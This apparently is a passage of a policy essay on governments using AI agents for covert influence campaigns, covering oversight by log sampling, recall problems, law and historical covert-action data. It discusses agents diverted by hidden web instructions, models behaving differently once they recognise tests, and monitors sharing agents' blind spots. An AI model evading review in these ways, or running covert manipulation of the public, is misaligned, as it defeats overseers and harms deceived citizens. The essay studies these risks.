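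SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer*, a think tank report about recruiting spies with AI, gives a fictional example in which an AI agent's conversations are fully auditable and a human officer takes over once the target shows interest. An accountable person would make the final decision to recruit. SCSP also concedes that an AI might exploit someone's personal tragedy in a way a human officer would reject.

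That concession suggests a drawback of perfect loyalty. An agent may refuse a task, but it is unlikely to warn the public the way Ephrem Yalike did by talking to reporters.

### What militaries have said they want

The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) reported on a technology wish list from US Special Operations Command (SOCOM). SOCOM hoped that within five to seven years it could buy systems of AI agents that would "increase the scale of influence operations". The agents would read what people were saying online, reply to posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material to support friendly arguments. They would also study the profiles and networks of people trying to discredit SOCOM's messages, and use that information to influence them. Planners would test campaigns on models of entire societies.

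A wish list does not show that SOCOM has bought or used such a system. SOCOM spokesman Dan Lessard said that Pentagon policy requires "human oversight and decision-making" for all AI capabilities and that these operations do not target Americans.

The promise is hard to reconcile with SOCOM's reason for wanting the technology, which was that events online move too fast for its staff. Having a person approve every reply removes most of the speed, but if a person approves only the goals and rules, the agents have roughly the freedom that Radio Free Europe's commentators had.

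SOCOM's leaders have kept asking for more capacity. In April 2025 its commander warned Congress of a "void" in information operations, according to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM leader warns of information operations 'void'* (2025). That November, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), a paper from the special operations university JSOU, urged special forces to write AI tools into their doctrine, including real-time analysis of public feeling. Anderson and Bradley (2026) told the Senate in *Statement for the Record* that SOCOM "deliberately accepts measured institutional risk" to speed up innovation, though they were describing the whole command, not propaganda agents. Admiral Frank Bradley, the current commander, has promised that there will "always be a human in the loop", but Task & Purpose reported this as a promise about lethal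 force.

Day-to-day rules lag behind these ambitions. In 2025 RAND found that the Pentagon had no department-wide plan for using generative AI in influence work, staff lacked training, and it was unclear who had authority to do what. RAND favours acquiring the technology, so it had no reason to exaggerate these problems.

Other American projects use similar techniques for different purposes. Army Cyber Command has mapped out a team of agents for defending networks, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated ‘personalities’ for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) describes a plan to imitate real people to fool an enemy's AI.

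The Chinese military has also shown an interest in generative AI as a tool for manipulating social media, as Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) told a congressional commission in *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, told The Intercept that countering such campaigns probably requires AI on a similar scale. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replied that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin". Her point applies directly to SOCOM's list, because an operator can use the same system to answer foreign propaganda and to silence a foreign critic.

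### Why logs and reviewers fall short

Reading everything would cancel much of the saving from AI, and committees like the MEK's struggle with live conversations. Sponsors could read a random sample instead. If a fraction r of items breach the instructions and a reviewer reads n of them, then:

Chance of seeing at least one breach = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If one item in every 1,000 contains a breach, a reviewer who reads a sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At 30 seconds per item, that takes 25 hours. But if the only serious breach is a single forged letter among 200,000 items, the same sample has a 1.5 per cent chance of including it. Sampling can therefore reveal a common fault in the agents' work, but it is unlikely to prevent a scandal caused by one item.

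An AI reviewer could read everything, but it might share the agents' blind spots, especially if it runs on the same model. Outsiders can also interfere with both the reviewer and the agents. Khlaaf warned that researchers have shown how easily people can divert agents, so a campaign might "produce material that was not intended". An agent that reads hostile websites is exposed to any instructions hidden there. Bradley said the US government was working to protect its data from attacks by AI agents, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

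Models also often recognise tests, so an agent that behaves well in a rehearsal may behave differently in a live campaign.

Sponsors also have a political reason to keep logs short or leave them unread, because a complete log is evidence against them. More logging would not change who is allowed to read the logs. The Church Committee's *The Foreign and Military Intelligence Operations of the United States* concluded that secrecy had shielded intelligence work from effective supervision by both the executive and Congress. Secrecy also limited the report itself, because the committee deleted three chapters at the agencies' request.

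### Human proxies and AI agents compared

| | Human proxies | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | May have a private cause or a second sponsor, and may rebel | No private cause, but training and the provider's rules can override the sponsor |
| Leaks | Staff can talk to reporters, even years later | Cannot sell a story, but instruction files and logs can leak whole |
| Speed | Usually slow enough for managers to notice a problem within days | Can publish thousands of items before anyone reads one |
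| Shared errors | Mistakes vary between people and desks | One bad line can mislead every agent at once |
| Recall | A dismissed proxy may carry on alone | An operator can stop every copy it controls, but published material remains |
| Outside witnesses | Colleagues, contractors and diplomats | The model provider, unless the model is open-weight |

A sponsor that hires a contractor to run a campaign with AI will have both kinds of problem.

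### Why stopping the agents does not recall the campaign

A stop order first has to reach everything still publishing, including scheduled posts like the Bangladeshi operator's videos. A contractor may have kept a copy of the standing instructions, and anyone who has an open-weight model's files can run it.

The amount a campaign has released by the time someone notices a problem depends on how fast it publishes and how long the problem goes unnoticed. Four days passed between the petrol bomb recipe on Radio Free Europe's Hungarian Service and the order to check scripts before broadcast. At its average rate, the service would have put out about 70 programmes in that time. A campaign publishing 200,000 items a day would release 800,000 in four days, and more than 8,000 in an hour.

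Deleting the original posts does not remove copies in private messages, on other websites or in the data that chatbots draw on. It can also destroy the evidence investigators need to warn the people who were misled. The sponsor could publish a retraction instead, but a convincing one would reveal its role.

Stopping an agent can also leave people worse informed than before. Someone who has spent weeks talking to a persona will know only that a friend has gone silent, and will keep believing whatever the friend told them. Limits on volume and a delay before publication are therefore more useful than a fast off switch, though both reduce the speed that makes agents attractive.

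### Providers and platforms

Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit covert influence operations, but an operator they ban can open new accounts or move to another model.

Governments can negotiate terms that ordinary customers cannot. In 2024 Anthropic said it might relax some of its rules for selected agencies, though not its ban on disinformation campaigns. By the end of August 2026 the Pentagon's own AI portal offered ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026), though this does not show that anyone there uses them for propaganda. A provider may see less of what happens on a government system, and nothing of a model that runs offline. Special forces want tools that work on "disconnected front lines", according to Defense One's *Smaller, easier, smarter* (2026).

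Social media companies mostly act against accounts that deceive people about who runs them, whether or not AI wrote the posts. Their rules do not cover radio stations or newspaper editors who are willing to run the material. The rules' effect also depends on how firmly a company enforces them. Facebook privately warned the Pentagon about the anti-vaccine campaign, but the campaign continued.

### European and American law

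The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates large platforms rather than the sponsors of influence campaigns. According to The Regulatory Review, platforms must assess risks such as information manipulation every year and give approved researchers access to data. These researchers could provide the independent scrutiny that secret programmes lack, although they would see only what happens on the platforms.

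The EU AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, but covert operators have reason to ignore that requirement. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A propagandist's article that an editor checked and published could therefore appear without a label.

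The United States has no equivalent of either law. California and several other states require some automated accounts to identify themselves, but in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March the White House recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI. Any national law would also have to respect the constitutional protection of anonymous political speech. This is a serious obstacle because a disclosure rule aimed at foreign agents could also expose domestic critics.

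Agreements between states have a gap similar to the one in the AI Act. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires its members to protect democratic processes from misuse of AI. But it does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It is uncertain whether any commitment that states made in 2026 goes further. A promise to stop influence operations would be hard to enforce, because a government could keep running them and deny it, as governments already do.

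## How much the historical record can predict

Historians know about many delegated operations because they went wrong, so a list of famous cases is a poor guide to how often operations go wrong. The political scientists Lindsey O'Rourke and Dov Levin have counted more systematically. O'Rourke recorded American attempts to replace foreign governments, and Levin recorded American and Soviet or Russian attempts to decide foreign elections. Propaganda was only one of the methods in both datasets, so the figures are indirect evidence about AI agents.

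### American attempts to replace governments

O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts to replace another state's political leadership between 1947 and 1989. An attempt is covert if the United States did not publicly acknowledge its role. O'Rourke counts whole campaigns, so three coups that the United States encouraged in Guatemala in 1954 are one case. Each case needed at least three primary documents as proof.

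The covert attempts succeeded 39 per cent of the time, where success means that the side the United States backed took power or, in a few elections, kept it. The success rate depended heavily on the method.

| Method | Campaigns | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting armed dissidents | 35 | 4 |
| Backing a military coup | 13 | 9 |
| Influencing an election | 16 | 12 |
| Total | 64 | 25 |

The election campaigns, which used secret funding and propaganda, most resemble modern influence operations. They had the highest success rate, but O'Rourke points out that many of the winning parties were already ahead in the polls.

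Overt attempts succeeded 66 per cent of the time, but there were only six, and the rate would have been half if one of the four successes had failed. The United States also tended to use open force only where it expected a quick victory. The difference between the overt and covert success rates is therefore weak evidence that secrecy itself makes an operation fail.

The later consequences were mostly bad. About half of the governments that came to power through these covert campaigns later fell to assassination, war, revolution or a coup. According to Ryan Grauer's summary in *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of the book, newly installed governments were no less likely to get into a military dispute with the United States over the following decade than governments it had left alone. Governments that survived an attempt to overthrow them were considerably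 more likely to. Target countries were also more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing in that decade, especially where the attempt failed.

### American and Russian interventions in elections

*Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) counted 117 interventions between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. To be counted, an intervention had to be a deliberate attempt by a state to help or hurt one side in another country's election, and it had to be costly or risk being so. The two powers intervened in about one in nine of the period's 937 competitive national elections. Of the interventions, 64.1 per cent were covert, meaning that voters did not know about them before election day.

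*Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extended the data to 2014 and rechecked the earlier years, which raised the number of cases by 37.4 per cent, to about 161. Levin counts each election separately, so the first version of the data lists eight American interventions in Italy where O'Rourke lists two campaigns.

Levin measures success by vote share and finds that an intervention raised the favoured side's share by about 3 percentage points on average, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1 to 6 points. In an interview for the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Inside Jobs*, Levin said that overt interventions added about 3 points more than covert ones. Together, these figures suggest that covert help added roughly 2 points. Much of that help was money or campaign expertise, so the effect of propaganda alone could be smaller.

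Overt help can work better partly because a promise can only influence voters who hear it. Levin's *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* gives the example of Yugoslavia in 2000, when the United States publicly promised to lift sanctions if Slobodan Milosevic lost power. Levin estimates that without American help the opposition candidate would not have won outright in the first round.

Interventions in a country's first competitive elections tended to backfire, reducing the favoured side's vote share by about 6.7 points. Levin attributes this to the local party, which had no experience of winning elections and asked its foreign backer for the wrong things. This is a delegation problem in which the proxy is loyal but incompetent.

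The evidence on later consequences is more tentative. Levin (2019), in *A Vote for Freedom?*, found "suggestive evidence" that covert interventions make democratic breakdown more likely. According to the HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024), Levin also linked interventions to more domestic terrorism, but found that countries usually did not retaliate when an intervention failed. This result is milder than O'Rourke's, perhaps because governments forgive election interference more easily than attempted coups.

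### What the datasets leave out

O'Rourke's definition excludes propaganda that was not part of an attempt to replace a government, so it would leave out the books the CIA sponsored and the Pentagon's campaign against the Sinovac vaccine. Levin includes smear campaigns, but only those around elections.

Neither author's headline figures measure drift, false reporting or replay. O'Rourke's 61 per cent failure rate is not a rate of lost control, because an operation can fail even if its proxies obey every order and can succeed even if they ignore several. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis on American covert operations, argues that the failures stemmed partly from how agencies planned together, not only from difficulties with proxies. If so, replacing the proxies with software would leave that cause of failure in place.

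### How exposure distorts the record

If failures come to light more often than successes, the known cases will make covert action look worse than it is. Suppose a share f of operations fail, and that a failure has a chance a of becoming known and a success a chance b. Then:

Failure rate among known cases = f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

Suppose a state runs 200 operations, and half of them fail. Reporters and rival governments expose 60 per cent of the failures and 20 per cent of the successes. Decades later, the state releases its records of 70 per cent of the remaining operations, regardless of how they turned out.

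| | Failures | Successes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Known at the time | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Known after the archives open | 88 | 76 | 54% |

The archives remove most of the distortion in this example because they add more successes than failures. They would remove less if officials had destroyed some files or released only those congressional investigators had requested.

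O'Rourke drew on thousands of declassified documents and checked the list against the "Family Jewels", a collection of potentially incriminating activities that the CIA compiled in the 1970s and declassified in 2007. It contained no case that O'Rourke had missed. A few successes could plausibly have stayed secret, but it would take 14, with no hidden failures, to raise the covert success rate to 50 per cent, and an implausible 53 to match the overt rate.

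The historical record can also understate how often operations fail. O'Rourke thinks any missing cases were probably small failures. This seems even more likely for influence operations, since fake accounts with no followers are rarely investigated.

Which cases a study counts also depends on the evidence it accepts. O'Rourke could not find primary documents to settle whether the United States had covertly influenced Philippine elections in the 1950s. Levin also accepts testimony from reliable former officials and reports by well-connected journalists, and includes the 1953 Philippine election, in which the intervening side drugged a candidate before a press conference.

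The figures on secrecy are much less reliable than those on success. O'Rourke concludes that most operations failed to stay covert, and reports that in more than 70 per cent of cases somebody publicly accused the United States at the time. But operations that nobody suspected are the most likely to be missing from O'Rourke's list, so the true rate of exposure was probably lower.

Even this partial correction is available for only two countries. For the Soviet Union, Levin relied mainly on summaries of KGB files that a disgruntled archivist, Vasili Mitrokhin, smuggled to the West. Levin found nothing comparable for China, Britain or France.

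The record of AI-run operations still depends heavily on companies that see only their own customers, and no one has yet been able to correct it from archives. Levin published data in 2016 that ended in 2000, to allow time for evidence of covert interventions to emerge. With the same 16-year gap, a fair count of the campaigns of 2026 would not be possible until about 2042.

### Whether the 1953 coup caused the 1979 revolution

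Even a complete list of operations would not show what they caused. O'Rourke tries to address this by matching, or comparing the countries that the United States targeted with similar countries that it left alone. Matching can only account for measured differences. If the CIA chose a country because its officers saw signs of trouble that no dataset recorded, matching would make trouble that was already coming look like an effect of the operation.

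Immediate results can also be uncertain. Cormac, Walton and Van Puyvelde (2021) note in *What constitutes successful covert action?* that the CIA's own historians still argue about how much the agency affected the Italian election of 1948. In Guatemala, the government collapsed just when the operation seemed beyond saving, and the CIA never found out why. Both operations count as successes in O'Rourke's data because the American-backed side took power.

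The hardest case is Iran, where the CIA feared blowback within months of the 1953 coup. On one reading, without the coup there would have been no revolution in 1979, or at least not such an anti-American one. The coup removed Mossadeq, a popular nationalist, and left the shah to rule with American support, so Iranians who came to hate the shah had good reason to hate the United States as well.

The opposing reading is that the CIA contributed less to the coup, and the coup less to the revolution. Some historians argue that forces inside Iran did at least as much as foreign agents to bring Mossadeq down, although Mark Gasiorowski has disputed one prominent version of that argument. If these historians are right, Mossadeq might have fallen anyway. The shah and his opponents also made many choices in the 26 years after the coup that could have led to a revolution or prevented one. CIA officers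 who took part defend the coup differently, arguing that the stability it brought was worth whatever came later, but that is a value judgement and does not settle what caused the revolution.

Cormac and colleagues say that nobody can prove what would have happened without the 1953 coup in Iran, and that CIA veterans and Iranian revolutionaries have told much the same story of American power. That story flattered the CIA and let the revolutionaries blame a foreign country, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

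It is easier to argue that the coup gave later Iranian leaders a genuine grievance to use against the United States than that it made the revolution possible. But propaganda was only one part of the coup, which also relied on bribed officers and hired crowds. The Iranian case is therefore weak evidence about the effects that propaganda alone would have decades later.

### Reasons AI might break the pattern

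The past is a good guide to AI agents only where the causes of failure remain the same. In the roundtable by Rovner and colleagues, Jon Lindsay lists four causes of failure that O'Rourke identified: vague orders that protect deniability, poor supervision, a habit of abandoning local allies, and the target's counterintelligence. An AI agent will not resent being abandoned, but the other three causes lie largely with the sponsor or the target, so changing the proxy would not remove them.

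The best reason to expect a break with the past is that large operations may become easier to hide. O'Rourke found that operations large enough to overthrow a powerful state were very hard to keep secret. If one person with an open-weight model can do the work of a large staff, a large operation no longer requires many people to know about it.

AI might also reduce a sponsor's dependence on local partners. Levin calls most election interventions "inside jobs" because foreign governments rarely know enough about another country's voters to intervene without help from a party there. In the Ralph Bunche Institute interview, Levin argued that AI makes fake news easier to create but does not reveal which of it changes votes. Consistent with this, the disclosed AI campaigns spread furthest when they had local help. But in recent experiments AI persuaded strangers better than professional canvassers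 could, so the need for local partners may not last.

Lindsay expects cheaper technology to bring more attempts but less influence, since low costs attract sponsors who care less about the result. Poor results might not deter these sponsors. Grauer notes that the first 18 covert American attempts against Soviet allies and other communist rivals all failed, but the United States kept trying until one succeeded in 1989.

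The historical record offers almost no guidance on the effects of an AI agent's speed. No human proxy could repeat one mistake thousands of times in an hour, so no past case shows how a sponsor or its rivals would react to an agent that did.

### Observations that would test the prediction

The table lists what earlier operations suggest will happen when states delegate to AI agents, with evidence that would support or weaken each expectation.

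| Expectation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will depart from their instructions | Logs of a real campaign in which agents published things their instructions forbade | Complete logs of several long campaigns with almost no such material |
| Sponsors will receive inflated reports | A leaked report that claims far more than independent measurements support | Leaked reports that match independent measurements, including bad results |
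| Propaganda will return to the sponsor | A planted claim that researchers trace through a chatbot into the sponsor's own official papers | Thorough searches of such papers that find no planted claims |
| Large operations will not stay secret | Archives in which most large AI campaigns came to light within a few years | Archives full of large AI campaigns that nobody had suspected |
| Cheap operations will multiply but achieve little | More campaigns each year, with less effect per campaign | A campaign with no local partner that measurably shifts a national vote |
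| Sponsors will be unable to recall a campaign | False claims that keep spreading after the sponsor shuts the agents down | False claims that soon disappear after a shutdown |
| Influence operations will rarely escalate conflicts | Several crises in which governments ignore heavy automated propaganda | A government that uses force over something an agent did without orders |

Some apparent evidence would not help. If AI companies disclosed twice as many campaigns next year, there might have been more campaigns, or the companies might have become better at detecting them or more willing to publish.

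A clean record would also mean little at first. Suppose that n fully automated campaigns run without an agent causing a scandal, and that each has the same independent chance r of causing one. By the usual statistical standard, the highest value of r that still fits this record is:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 12 campaigns without a scandal, the true risk of one could still be as high as 22 per cent per campaign. It would take about 60 campaigns without a scandal to lower that limit to 5 per cent. No publicly known state campaign has been fully automated.
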